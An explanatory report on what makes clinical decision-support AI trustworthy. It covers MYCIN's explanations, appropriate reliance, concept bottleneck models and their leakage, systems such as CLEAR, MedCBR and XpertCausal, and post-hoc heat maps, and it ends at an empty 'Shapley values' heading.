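# What makes clinical AI trustworthy: interpretability, grounding and human control

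## Clinical decision support and what trust in it means

A clinical decision support system is software that gives patient-specific information or recommendations to someone making a clinical decision. That person is usually a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, and remains responsible for what happens to the patient. Research on computer-aided diagnosis began in the 1960s, and the term "clinical decision support" now covers tools that have little in common technically.

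*Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers* (Tun, Abdul Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviews 27 studies, which include an example of each main kind of tool. A cardiovascular risk score uses measurements such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol to estimate the probability of a heart attack or stroke over a set number of years. An image classifier labels photographs of the back of the eye to detect diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. Another study used ChatGPT to enhance the alerts about diabetes medication in patients' electronic records. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that is trained on text and generates sentences. A doctor can check the classifier's label by looking at the retina again, but a paragraph of advice may contain several claims that each need checking.

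People who build and study these systems often ask for three properties besides accuracy. Clinicians should be able to follow how the system reached its output (interpretability), trace its claims to medical knowledge or the patient's record (grounding), and correct, restrict or overrule it (controllability). People disagree about whether a system needs all three. The program that illustrates these ideas most clearly dates from the 1970s.

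### From MYCIN to language models

MYCIN was a Stanford University program that identified the likely bacteria behind a serious infection and recommended antibiotics. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules that the team drew from infectious disease specialists. Under one rule, if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain) and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*.

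The .8 is a certainty factor. The team asked specialists how much more strongly they would believe a conclusion *h* once they knew the evidence *e*. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the project's book, the answer approximates (P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)), so a belief that rises from 0.5 to 0.9 has a factor of 0.8. The team later decided that the numbers also reflected the danger of leaving an organism untreated. A doctor who read .8 as a plain probability would therefore have misread it, even though the rule was in English.

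MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, the program looked up the rules that reach a conclusion about identity, then the facts those rules needed, and prompted the doctor for whatever it could not infer. At any prompt the doctor could type WHY. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which the program prompts the doctor for whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and the program prints the rule it is trying to apply: the organism is already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen, so if the infection did not start in hospital, the organism probably belongs to the enterobacteriaceae family. A second WHY brings up the next rule, which uses the family to find the identity. The command HOW instead shows where a fact came from. When the doctor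 asks how the program established the gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

This facility began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, another chapter of the same book, traces it to a command that displayed the current rule in program code, which the team then translated into English. The chapter also credits a 1973 essay by Gorry, who worked on a kidney disease program at MIT. Gorry wanted each step of a deduction to be visible so that an expert could correct it, so on this account interpretability was a means to control. The chapter's second reason for explanation is that doctors are morally and legally responsible for acting on advice and so need to understand its basis.

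MYCIN's advice was good. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues gave ten difficult meningitis cases to the program and to nine human prescribers, including five Stanford faculty specialists. Eight outside experts, who did not know that one prescriber was a computer, rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five specialists. No human prescriber scored higher than MYCIN, though ten cases is a small test.

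Even so, the team never tried MYCIN on hospital wards and retired the knowledge base in 1978. A consultation meant typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, and doctors could not enter important information until the program prompted for it. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, reported that few medical AI programs, if any, had an active role as consultants to physicians. They partly blamed the rules, because as a rule base grew, new rules interfered with old ones in ways that its developers had not expected and could not easily repair.

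Upkeep also took a lot of work. *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010) describes a University of Pittsburgh project that stored a profile of findings for each disease. To write one profile, a contributor read 50 to 250 journal articles, which typically took two to four weeks of full-time work. By 2010, about 50 person-years of work had gone into the knowledge base. When a colleague proposed a richer design, the project's senior physician, Jack Myers, replied that he did not have another person-century of work left in him. Some 1 to 3% of the known findings for a typical disease changed each year. Miller considers findings easier to keep current than treatments, because the best treatments change within a few years.

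Neural networks avoid much of this labour because they learn from examples. They store what they learn in large arrays of numbers, which nobody can read the way a doctor reads a rule. Jiménez-Ruiz, Alam and colleagues (2026) write in *Neurosymbolic AI in Medicine* that deep learning models provide no explanations and no way to verify how they will perform in new settings, while symbolic systems can be inspected but are hard to build and maintain, and handle unstructured input such as images poorly.

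LLMs then brought back explanations in English. MYCIN had answered HOW questions from a stored record of the rules it had run. An LLM instead generates its explanation as more text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation is what researchers call faithful, meaning that it describes what produced the answer. An LLM can also give a fluent, well-organised justification for a wrong recommendation, which makes the error harder to catch than a wrong label with no explanation.

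### Trust, trustworthiness and appropriate reliance

Trust is a user's attitude toward a system. Trustworthiness consists of the qualities of a system that justify relying on it for a stated task, and a system can have either without the other. MYCIN's ratings, for example, were for choosing drugs in meningitis and are no reason to rely on it for anything else. Tun and colleagues argue that trust has value only when people place it in something reliable, and that misplaced trust in medicine can lead to deaths.

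The review identified eight themes that affect health workers' trust in these systems, including transparency, training, usability, clinical reliability and control. Some of these bear on whether a system deserves trust, but training and a smooth fit with the working day could make staff comfortable even with a system that gives bad advice. Sixteen of the 27 studies were purely qualitative, so the review is a better guide to what clinicians say they want than to whether their trust was well placed.

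Reliance is the behaviour of following a system's advice. It is appropriate when the clinician follows correct advice and rejects incorrect advice.

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician departs from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **System is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance: the patient loses the benefit of good advice |
| **System is wrong** | Overreliance: the error reaches the patient | Appropriate reliance: the clinician stops the error |

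One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence against it.

How often clinicians accept a system's advice is a poor measure of whether they rely on it appropriately. Suppose a system is right in 90 of 100 cases. One doctor accepts the 90 correct recommendations and rejects the ten wrong ones. Another also accepts 90, but rejects ten correct recommendations and accepts all ten wrong ones. Both have the same acceptance rate, but the second doctor has wrongly accepted or rejected advice 20 times. Experiments on reliance therefore have to record whether the advice was correct as well as whether the clinician took it.

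Using the table also requires someone to judge whether a recommendation is right, which in medicine is sometimes a matter of opinion. In one of Yu and colleagues' cases, MYCIN prescribed penicillin for meningococcal meningitis. Four of the eight experts had chosen the same drug, but the other four wanted a second antibiotic with it and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) argues that a recommendation can also be accurate for patients in general and still be wrong for a particular patient, given what that patient values and how they live.

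When making a decision, the clinician does not know which row of the table applies. The main argument for interpretability, grounding and controllability is that they help by giving the clinician signs that the advice is wrong and a way to act on those signs.

### The three properties

**Interpretability** is the degree to which a person can follow how a system reached its output. For example, a network trained to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, on chest X-rays may learn to detect drains instead if many of the positive training images show a drain that doctors had already inserted. It would do well on test images from the same hospital but miss the patients whose effusion nobody had yet noticed. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues give a simplified rule for the same diagnosis, in which an enlarged heart and an obscured diaphragm together indicate effusion. A radiologist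 who could extract the network's reasoning in that form would quickly notice a drain among the conditions.

Some researchers distinguish interpretability, which is how easily a person can understand a model's behaviour, from explainability, which is whether the model's outputs come with a justification (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026, *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*). An LLM readily supplies justifications, but its behaviour may still be hard to understand.

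A person can also follow a rule perfectly and still not know whether to believe it. Clancey describes this problem in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, having met it when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. His example is the rule against prescribing tetracycline to a child under eight. The rule didn't include the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bone and blackens the permanent teeth. A doctor who knows that the harm is stained teeth can weigh it against an infection that no other drug will treat. MYCIN's builders stored literature citations alongside the rules, but the program could only print them as text.

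**Grounding** means tying a system's claims to identifiable medical sources or to the patient's record, so that someone can check them. It should prevent a familiar LLM failure, in which an unsupported answer reads just like a correct one. Suppose a pharmacist asks an assistant for the highest safe dose of a diabetes drug for a patient with poor kidney function, and it gives a figure that appears in no guideline. If the answer included the guideline passage and the patient's latest kidney result, the pharmacist could find the mistake in a minute. Without them, the pharmacist has to redo the research or trust an unchecked number.

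**Controllability** is the degree to which clinicians or institutions can change, restrict or overrule what a system does, with predictable effect. For example, a hospital's infection team might drop an antibiotic from its first-line list because local bacteria have become resistant. If the software keeps recommending the drug, a junior doctor on a night shift might accept the default. Even if every doctor understands the recommendation and its source, the hospital cannot correct it when only the vendor can alter the software.

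The words "with predictable effect" matter here. MYCIN's builders intended each rule to be something an expert could modify independently of the others. Schwartz and colleagues thought the rules were largely independent in appearance only, because an author had to anticipate how every rule would interact with every other. If they are right, being allowed to edit a system gives a hospital less control than it seems to. Omeljančiuk and colleagues focus more on the individual clinician, and ask for the primacy of clinical judgement and a ban on forced automation. Their argument is an ethical one about who should decide, and it does not address how well clinicians use that authority.

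### Grounding and concept mapping

Logicians use the word "grounding" in a different sense. A rule about enlarged hearts works on the term "enlarged heart", but an X-ray is a grid of pixel values, so something has to decide whether the term applies to the image. Scaraggi and colleagues call this the symbol grounding problem, a long-standing open challenge. This report calls it concept mapping, which means turning words, images or signals into defined clinical terms that rules can use.

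A rule and the findings fed into it can be wrong independently of each other. A rule may be well grounded in a current guideline while the network feeding it labels a normal heart as enlarged because a bedside X-ray, taken from the front, magnifies the heart's outline. The conclusion is then wrong although every source is sound. MYCIN mostly avoided this problem because the doctor looked down the microscope or read the laboratory report, then typed in the result. Software that reads the image itself removes the need for typing but may misread the image.

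### What the three properties leave out

A system could be readable, well sourced and easy to overrule and still be wrong too often to be worth consulting. Accuracy needs to be measured separately, as does robustness, which is whether a system copes with unusual or faulty input. MYCIN had legible rules, but when the computer scientist John McCarthy told it, as a trick, that a culture from a male patient came from amniotic fluid, the program accepted it.

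Fairness is harder still to judge in a single consultation. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues list biased training data among the main concerns about medical AI because it can lead to unequal or unsafe results across patient groups. A doctor who sees one patient at a time may find each explanation reasonable and never notice that the system misses a disease more often in women than in men. Detecting that difference requires comparing results across many patients. Privacy can also conflict with grounding, since a system that checks its claims against the patient's record needs access to it.

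### Neurosymbolic systems

Many attempts to achieve all three properties use neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols such as rules, logic or a knowledge graph. The network handles images and free text, and the symbolic part holds knowledge that people can read and edit. Much of that knowledge comes from ontologies, which are formal vocabularies of defined terms and their relations, such as SNOMED CT, which the British health service uses to harmonise clinical codes. A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple of two entities and the relation between them, for example *pleural effusion – has symptom – breathlessness*. Researchers disagree about which systems count as neurosymbolic. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues, who favour the approach, leave open whether an LLM that looks up facts in a knowledge graph qualifies. They also concede that medical knowledge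 graphs are still incomplete, a long-standing problem with hand-built knowledge, and that a link nobody has entered cannot support an explanation.

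## Models that reason through clinical concepts

A developer can make a system interpretable by limiting its structure so that people can directly follow how it gets from input to output. The alternative is to leave the model opaque and explain its answers afterwards, for instance with a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influenced an image classifier. Medicine has long used the first approach, starting with arithmetic that doctors could do at the bedside.

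### Point scores and additive models

CURB-65, a score for the severity of pneumonia, gives one point each for confusion, high blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and being 65 or older. A doctor can add it up in seconds and see which findings produced the total. It is also crude, since a 64-year-old gets no point for age and a 95-year-old gets the same point as a 65-year-old.

An additive model replaces the points with curves. Its score is b + f₁(age) + f₂(urea) + f₃(breathing rate) and so on, and training fits each curve to patient records. Because the model only adds the terms, a plot of f₁ shows everything age contributes to the score.

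Rich Caruana and colleagues showed in 2015 why such plots matter. They returned to pneumonia records from the 1990s, in which an earlier project had found a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved many of them. But a model that used the pattern to decide who could go home would have discharged people in danger. The earlier project's most accurate model was a neural network, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody could find. Caruana's additive model also learned the asthma effect, but as a visible term that a doctor could recognise as misleading and a developer could remove.

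Additive models need inputs that already mean something to a doctor, such as age or urea. A single X-ray pixel has no clinical meaning by itself, so a doctor could not interpret a curve for every pixel.

### How a concept bottleneck works

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that predicts named findings from an image and then uses them to make a diagnosis. A neural network g scores the image x for each finding on a list that people have chosen, so c = g(x). A second function f produces the diagnosis from those scores alone, so y = f(c). The scores form a bottleneck because the image can affect the diagnosis only through them.

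Suppose a model for heart failure has two concepts, an enlarged heart and an effusion, and f is the weighted sum

logit = −2 + 3 × (enlarged heart) + 2 × (effusion).

The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)) turns the logit into a probability. For one X-ray, the network scores the enlarged heart at 0.9 and the effusion at 0.2. The logit is −2 + 2.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, which gives a probability of 0.75. A radiologist can see that the enlarged heart contributes most of the evidence. If she sees fluid that the network missed, she changes the effusion score to 1. This raises the logit by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and the probability to 0.94. If she decides instead that the heart is normal and sets that score to 0, the probability drops to 0.17.

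To train such a model, developers need images labelled with both the concepts and the diagnosis. In sequential training, they first fit g to the concept labels, then fit f to the scores that g produces. In joint training, they fit both parts at once and minimise the diagnosis error plus λ times the concept error. If λ is small, the scores can differ from their labels whenever that improves the diagnosis. Koh and colleagues also tried independent training, which fits f to the true concept labels instead of the predicted scores.

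They tested the design on 36,369 examples from a study of knee osteoarthritis. The bottleneck models predicted ten findings, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and used them to predict a severity grade from 0 to 3. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.418 for both sequential and joint training, against 0.441 for an ordinary network, so the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. It did increase errors on a second task, naming bird species from photographs. The ordinary network was wrong 17.5% of the time, the joint model 19.9% and the sequential model 24.3%. The difference makes sense because radiologists assign the knee grade from those ten findings, whereas a list of 112 bird attributes may leave out details that separate two species.

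Koh and colleagues then simulated a radiologist's corrections by replacing predicted concepts with their labelled values. Correcting two of the ten knee findings cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The same corrections slightly increased the error of a joint model trained with λ = 0.01. That model's concept scores no longer matched the findings they were named after, so the true values were the wrong input for f.

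### Costly labels and missing concepts

People have to label the concepts, and experts disagree about them. In *Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound* (2024), Bunnell, Glaser and colleagues built a bottleneck from the five properties radiologists use to describe a breast mass in BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's standard vocabulary. One radiologist annotated 10,291 images, and a second read 900 of them as a check. The table shows their agreement and the model's performance on each property. Agreement is measured by Cohen's κ, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when two readers always agree. Performance is measured by AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5.

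| Property of the mass | Agreement between readers (κ) | Model's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.730 | 0.916 |
| Echo pattern | 0.701 | 0.921 |
| Shape | 0.675 | 0.901 |
| Orientation | 0.568 | 0.842 |
| Posterior features (shadow or brightness behind the mass) | 0.309 | 0.616 |

The model did worst where the readers agreed least. More images would probably not fix that, because the network would still be learning from one reader's uncertain labels. The disagreement between readers also limits what correction can achieve, since two radiologists might correct the same score in opposite directions.

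A concept list can also be incomplete, and a strict bottleneck cannot use a sign missing from the list, even if the image shows it clearly. One remedy is a side channel, which carries information from the image to the diagnosis without passing through the concepts. Koh and colleagues point out that the side channel may already contain the finding a clinician is trying to correct, in which case changing the concept's score no longer removes the finding's influence. In *Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) instead added concepts from a bank they built from medical literature, and trained the model on these together with the expert-labelled ones.

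Other developers avoid hand labelling by having software find and name the concepts. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes one such method, which its developers tried on skin images among others, and identifies two hazards. An automated agent names the concepts, so a person should review the names before anyone relies on them. The bottleneck also learns to match an existing opaque model. If that model uses a shortcut, such as recognising a treated effusion by its chest drain, the bottleneck may reproduce the shortcut under the name of a real clinical concept.

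### Leakage

Even a complete, well-labelled bottleneck can hide information. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy findings such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the biopsy concepts. During training, the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the grade score. Scores of 0.90 and 0.97 both look like "high grade" to a doctor, but f could treat one as a local tumour and the other as a cancer that has spread. A doctor who corrects the grade would also erase the hidden signal and change the recommendation for a reason unrelated to grade.

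This is leakage, and it does not show up in ordinary accuracy figures. Diagnostic accuracy may even improve, and the concept scores can still fall on the right side of 0.5. Parisini and colleagues detect leakage with mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the predicted score for a concept carries more information about the diagnosis than the concept's true value does, the surplus must be leakage. They call the average surplus the concepts-task leakage score. A second score measures how much more information the predicted concepts carry about each other than the true values do.

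In a synthetic test, the models had to learn two yes-or-no concepts and a label that was positive if either concept was present. With λ = 0.01, the models' scores for the first concept were distributed more like the label than like the concept. The two leakage scores were also better than earlier measures at predicting how well different models responded to corrections.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a test in which researchers keep only the concepts known to be irrelevant to the diagnosis and check how accurately the model still predicts it. If the score for an irrelevant finding helps predict cancer, the score must contain information about something other than that finding.

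A low leakage score alone does not show that a model is interpretable. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports the concepts-task leakage score for four designs, each trained once. A standard bottleneck scored 0.052, and a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score, scored 0.098. The lowest score was 0.002, from a design whose concepts leaked almost nothing because it predicts the label from the image instead of from them. Leakage estimates can also be unstable. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that their measure varied with the classifier used to compute it, and they validated it mainly on synthetic data.

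The surest way to prevent leakage is a hard bottleneck, which trains the two parts independently and rounds every concept score to 0 or 1 so that the decimals can't carry extra information. Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty, such as a score of 0.6 for a faint effusion. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a less strict method that adds a leakage penalty to the training objective.

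Some researchers think leakage can be useful. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that accuracy can fall substantially when the final predictor can use only the bottleneck. Parisini and colleagues think a model that leaks may be unsafe for critical clinical decisions. Whether to allow leakage depends on what the concepts are for. Some leakage may be acceptable in exchange for a better diagnosis if a clinician will only glance at the concepts as a summary, but it undermines the reason for having them if the clinician is supposed to correct them. Even without leakage, concept scores can misrepresent their concepts, as *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shows.

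### What a correction does to the diagnosis

Bunnell and colleagues measured how correcting a model's concepts affected cancer diagnosis. Their abstract reports that corrections raised the AUROC from 0.876 to 0.885, but the detailed results show a rise from 0.863 to 0.885 for the simplest model, whose final step is a weighted sum. In those results, 0.876 appears only as the score of a comparison network without concepts, under a stricter rule for matching detected masses to real ones. Both reported increases come from correcting every wrong concept in an image at once, so neither is a gain per concept.

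How Bunnell and colleagues corrected the scores mattered more than this discrepancy. The AUROC of 0.885 came from minimal correction, which moves a wrong score just past the threshold, to 0.51 for the right answer. When they moved it to 0.99, as a confident radiologist might, the AUROC fell to 0.839, lower than with no correction. They suggest that the final step was trained mostly on uncertain scores, with few so extreme. In their model with a side channel, minimal correction did not change the AUROC (0.875 before and after), probably because the diagnosis relied on the side channel instead of the named concepts.

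Correcting only some of the errors can also make a prediction worse. For example, a patient with heart failure might have an enlarged heart but no effusion, while the network scores the enlarged heart at 0.2 and the effusion at 0.9. These errors partly cancel, so the heart failure formula gives a probability of 0.60, compared with 0.73 if both concepts were corrected. If a radiologist notices only the false effusion and sets it to 0, the probability falls to 0.20, although her correction was accurate.

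Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, examined training methods meant to prevent such damage. They split the effect of corrections into harm, the average amount by which corrections increase the prediction error, and useful gain, the average amount by which they reduce it. The final error is therefore the starting error plus harm minus gain. On three collections of breast ultrasound images, they compared training that minimises the average error over possible corrections with training that minimises the worst-case error. Both models had the same starting predictions, so only their response to corrections differed. In all 21 comparisons, worst-case training reduced useful gain by more than it reduced harm, so predictions after correction were worse than with average-error training. A model that hardly responds to corrections does little harm by this measure, so a developer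 who reports only harm could be describing a system that clinicians cannot steer.

These experiments all took their corrections from stored labels, so they show how a model responds to a correct finding. A real radiologist would have to spot the model's mistake first, and would sometimes enter a wrong finding.

### CLEAR and its reviewers

Recent systems get their concepts from text that radiologists have already written, which removes much of the labelling. *CLEAR* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 873,342 pairs of chest X-rays and reports from 239,091 patients. An LLM broke the reports into 368,294 short observations, such as "mild cardiomegaly" (a slightly enlarged heart). The model converts an X-ray and each observation into lists of numbers, and the similarity between the two lists is the concept score. A classifier can then use all the scores or a selected few.

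Han and colleagues compared CLEAR with CheXzero, a 2022 model that also learned from X-rays and reports but has no concept layer, and the results were mixed. The supplement to *CLEAR* reports that, on a Vietnamese collection, CLEAR reached an AUROC of 0.937 for pneumonia against CheXzero's 0.889, and 0.793 against 0.662 for nodules and masses. CLEAR did worse at detecting an enlarged heart, with 0.782 against 0.936, and was also behind on that finding in the Spanish and American collections.

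In the *Peer Review File* published by Nature Biomedical Engineering, one referee objected that CLEAR's interpretability was "conceptual rather than actionable". Han and colleagues replied with an experiment on enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the central outline of the chest. Their classifier for this condition had an AUROC of 0.727, and its most influential concepts mostly concerned atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung that often had the same label in the training data. They kept only the 49,167 observations about the central chest and refitted the final classifier, which raised the AUROC to 0.784.

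That is good evidence that readable concepts can help developers find and repair a shortcut. It is weaker evidence that they can help a doctor seeing a patient, because the repair required refitting the classifier on training data. The repair was also incomplete, since CheXzero had scored 0.896 on the same condition before anyone trained a classifier on the misleading labels.

The referee also doubted whether radiologists could tell valid concepts from artefacts in the data. Han and colleagues had three radiologists rate the ten most influential concepts for each of 13 diagnoses. The radiologists judged 89.8% relevant to the diagnosis, 10.2% real but non-specific, and none an artefact or shortcut. But for enlarged cardiomediastinum, where the authors had already found a shortcut, they rated 80% of the concepts real but non-specific. Atelectasis is a genuine finding, so they did not call it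 an artefact even when the classifier used it as a shortcut. Experts can therefore approve a plausible list of concepts and miss a shortcut that only testing reveals.

The referee also objected to the claim that every prediction was "traceable to specific radiological observations", because the scores reflect statistical similarity and do not establish that a finding is present in the image. The authors agreed and now describe predictions as decomposable into weighted contributions. One of the concepts selected for CLEAR's bottleneck illustrates the problem: "Small bilateral pleural effusions have worsened", which no single X-ray can show. Its score must reflect something else, perhaps that effusions tend to be large by the time a radiologist describes them as worse. The referee still considered the advance over earlier work modest, but the journal accepted the revised paper.

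A system is easier to check when it shows where it found each concept. *Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning* (Huy, Tran and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that compares regions of a new image with stored examples of each concept and shows the matching regions side by side. In the paper's illustration, the model diagnoses fluid in the lungs partly because it has found an enlarged heart. The doctor sees that the heart is normal, so she rejects that concept, which sets its score to zero. She also marks the part of the lung that matters, and the model changes its diagnosis to tuberculosis.

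### Bringing in medical knowledge

Concepts can also come from an established vocabulary. *An Explainable Biomedical Foundation Model via Large-Scale Concept-Enhanced Vision-Language Pre-training* (Nie, He and colleagues, 2025) presents ConceptCLIP, a model trained on 23 million captioned images from 6.2 million scientific articles. Software matched terms in the captions to the Unified Medical Language System, a large collection of medical vocabularies. The model then learned to link whole images to their captions and image regions to individual terms.

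A bottleneck built on ConceptCLIP beat the next best bottleneck by 6.13% in AUC (also called AUROC). In most settings it matched or outperformed opaque models fully trained for the task, while bottlenecks built on other medical models consistently did worse than those opaque models. This suggests that poor concept recognition, rather than the bottleneck itself, causes part of the usual loss in accuracy. People still have to specify ConceptCLIP's concepts in advance, and the researchers say it needs more validation in real clinics.

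A vocabulary lists findings but not what they imply. *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (Harmanani, Long and colleagues, 2026) presents MedCBR, a system that uses the BI-RADS guideline to supply those implications. One model writes training reports from the image, the labelled concepts and the guideline. A second learns to predict both the concepts and the diagnosis. An LLM then writes an explanation from the two predictions and the guideline text. MedCBR reached an AUROC of 0.942 on breast ultrasound and 0.840 on mammography.

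MedCBR predicts the diagnosis from general image features, alongside the concepts rather than from them. It is therefore not a concept bottleneck, and correcting a concept could change the explanation but not the diagnosis. When Harmanani and colleagues added a strict bottleneck to their basic image model, AUROC fell from 0.935 to 0.918 on ultrasound and from 0.824 to 0.818 on mammography, while accuracy on bird species fell from 85.7% to 67.0%. On the medical tasks, that is a small loss in exchange for concepts that determine the diagnosis.

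An evaluation of MedCBR and MedGemma shows that a model can explain its reasoning well and still miss most cancers. A radiologist scored the models' written reasoning on 20 cases. MedGemma, a general medical model that received the image and the guideline, scored 100% for interpreting individual concepts and for combining them, but it detected only 35% of the cancers on ultrasound. It applied the guideline correctly to findings that did not match the image. MedCBR scored slightly lower for its reasoning but detected 82.5% of the cancers.

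Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, kept the bottleneck and put the medical knowledge into its second half. Most bottlenecks reason from findings to disease. Their model, XpertCausal, describes how diseases produce findings and then works backwards, as a probabilistic version of QMR, the Pittsburgh diagnosis program, did in 1990. A radiologist first marked the link between each of six diagnostic labels and each of 11 findings as strong, weak or absent. The model then uses a noisy-OR formula for the probability of finding k, given a set of diseases y:

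P(cₖ = 1 | y) = 1 − (1 − λₖ) × ∏ (1 − ηⱼₖ)

The product runs over the diseases j that are present. Here ηⱼₖ is the chance that disease j alone produces the finding, and the leak term λₖ is the chance that it appears for some unlisted reason. This λ is unrelated to the training weight, and the leak term is unrelated to leakage. The formula assumes that each cause can produce the finding independently of the others, and that the finding is absent only if none of them produces it.

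Suppose the finding is pleural disease, with a leak term of 0.05, a strong link of 0.7 from pleural effusion and a weak link of 0.1 from cardiac failure. The probability of the finding is 1 − 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.74 in a patient with both conditions and 0.05 in a patient with neither. To diagnose a patient, XpertCausal scores how well each combination of diseases would account for the predicted findings, weights that score by how common the combination was in the training data, and converts the results into probabilities using Bayes' rule. Training can adjust the strength of a link but cannot create one that the radiologist marked as absent.

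Rafferty and colleagues tested it on 40,083 X-rays and reports. They gave every concept model the same network for recognising findings, so the models differed only in their second half.

| Model | AUROC for diagnosis | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| XpertCausal | 0.797 | 0.008 |
| Same formula, links learned freely from data | 0.763 | 0.010 |
| Bottleneck with a decision tree | 0.736 | 0.025 |
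| Ordinary network without concepts | 0.683 | 0.038 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and how often the disease was present. The model that was free to learn its own links acquired one of 0.46 from pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, to the finding "unremarkable", which implies that a collapsed lung often makes an X-ray look normal. The radiologist's input prevented XpertCausal from learning that link.

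The model's main weakness is recognising concepts. The shared network had an average AUROC of 0.801 over the 11 findings, with 0.865 for an enlarged heart but only 0.725 for consolidation, the filling of air spaces that is typical of pneumonia. The researchers extracted the findings and diagnoses from the same reports by matching phrases, which may favour models that predict one from the other. A single radiologist defined the concepts and links. The model has not yet been tested on X-rays from another hospital, and radiologists have not formally assessed its explanations.

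## Explanations produced after the answer

Many image classifiers have no layer of named findings for a doctor to read, so developers explain their predictions with a separate method after training. Finzel (2025), in *Toward trustworthy AI with integrative explainable AI frameworks*, calls these explanations post-hoc and distinguishes two ways of making them. Model-specific methods use the network's internal calculations. Model-agnostic methods only change the input and record how the output changes, so a hospital could use one on a product whose internals the vendor keeps secret.

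Unlike MYCIN's answers to HOW, a post-hoc explanation is an estimate from a second program, and it can be wrong even when the diagnosis is right. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, therefore distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility, meaning how well it matches what a clinician expects. A heat map over a tumour is plausible, but it is faithful only if that region drove the prediction. A map that highlights the lettering in the corner of an X-ray looks absurd, but it may correctly show that a bad model relied on the lettering.

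### Heat maps

A saliency map, or heat map, is computed from an image, a trained network and one of the labels the network can give. The simplest version colours each pixel by the gradient ∂S/∂x, where S is the network's score for that label and x is the pixel's brightness. The gradient measures how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.

Grad-CAM, one of the most common methods in radiology, works on a coarser scale. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of small grids, often 7 by 7 cells, and each grid responds to a different pattern. Grad-CAM uses gradients to calculate how strongly each grid affects the score, weights the grids by that effect and adds them together. It then stretches the result over the original image. Each cell of a 7 by 7 grid covers about 2% of the picture, so the map cannot trace the outline of a small nodule.

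LIME is an alternative that works with any type of model. It divides the image into patches, hides different combinations of them and fits a simple weighted sum that predicts the model's output from the patches left visible. The patches with the largest weights become the explanation.

All of these methods show which region mattered, but not which feature of that region the network used. Suppose a classifier labels an X-ray "heart failure" and the map highlights the heart. The map could look the same whether the network responded to the size of the heart or to a pacemaker that many heart failure patients in the training data had.

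Heat maps also miss lesions more often than their appearance suggests. The review for radiologists cites a mammography study that measured how often the brightest point fell inside the lesion that experts had marked. The rate was 0.41 for Grad-CAM, and 0.30 and 0.35 for two variants.

Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, applied Grad-CAM, LIME and a third method, SHAP, to the same chest X-ray classifier. The pixels that each method ranked as most important overlapped little with those from the others. On 921 X-rays with marked abnormalities, all three often missed the marked area. A radiologist rated the explanations for 60 X-rays on a scale from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant) and gave most of them 0. Rafferty and colleagues were comparing these methods with their own concept-based model, which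 scored better.

The radiologist's scores measure plausibility. Looking at the maps is not enough to tell whether they misrepresented the classifier or correctly showed that it used irrelevant parts of the image.

### Shapley values

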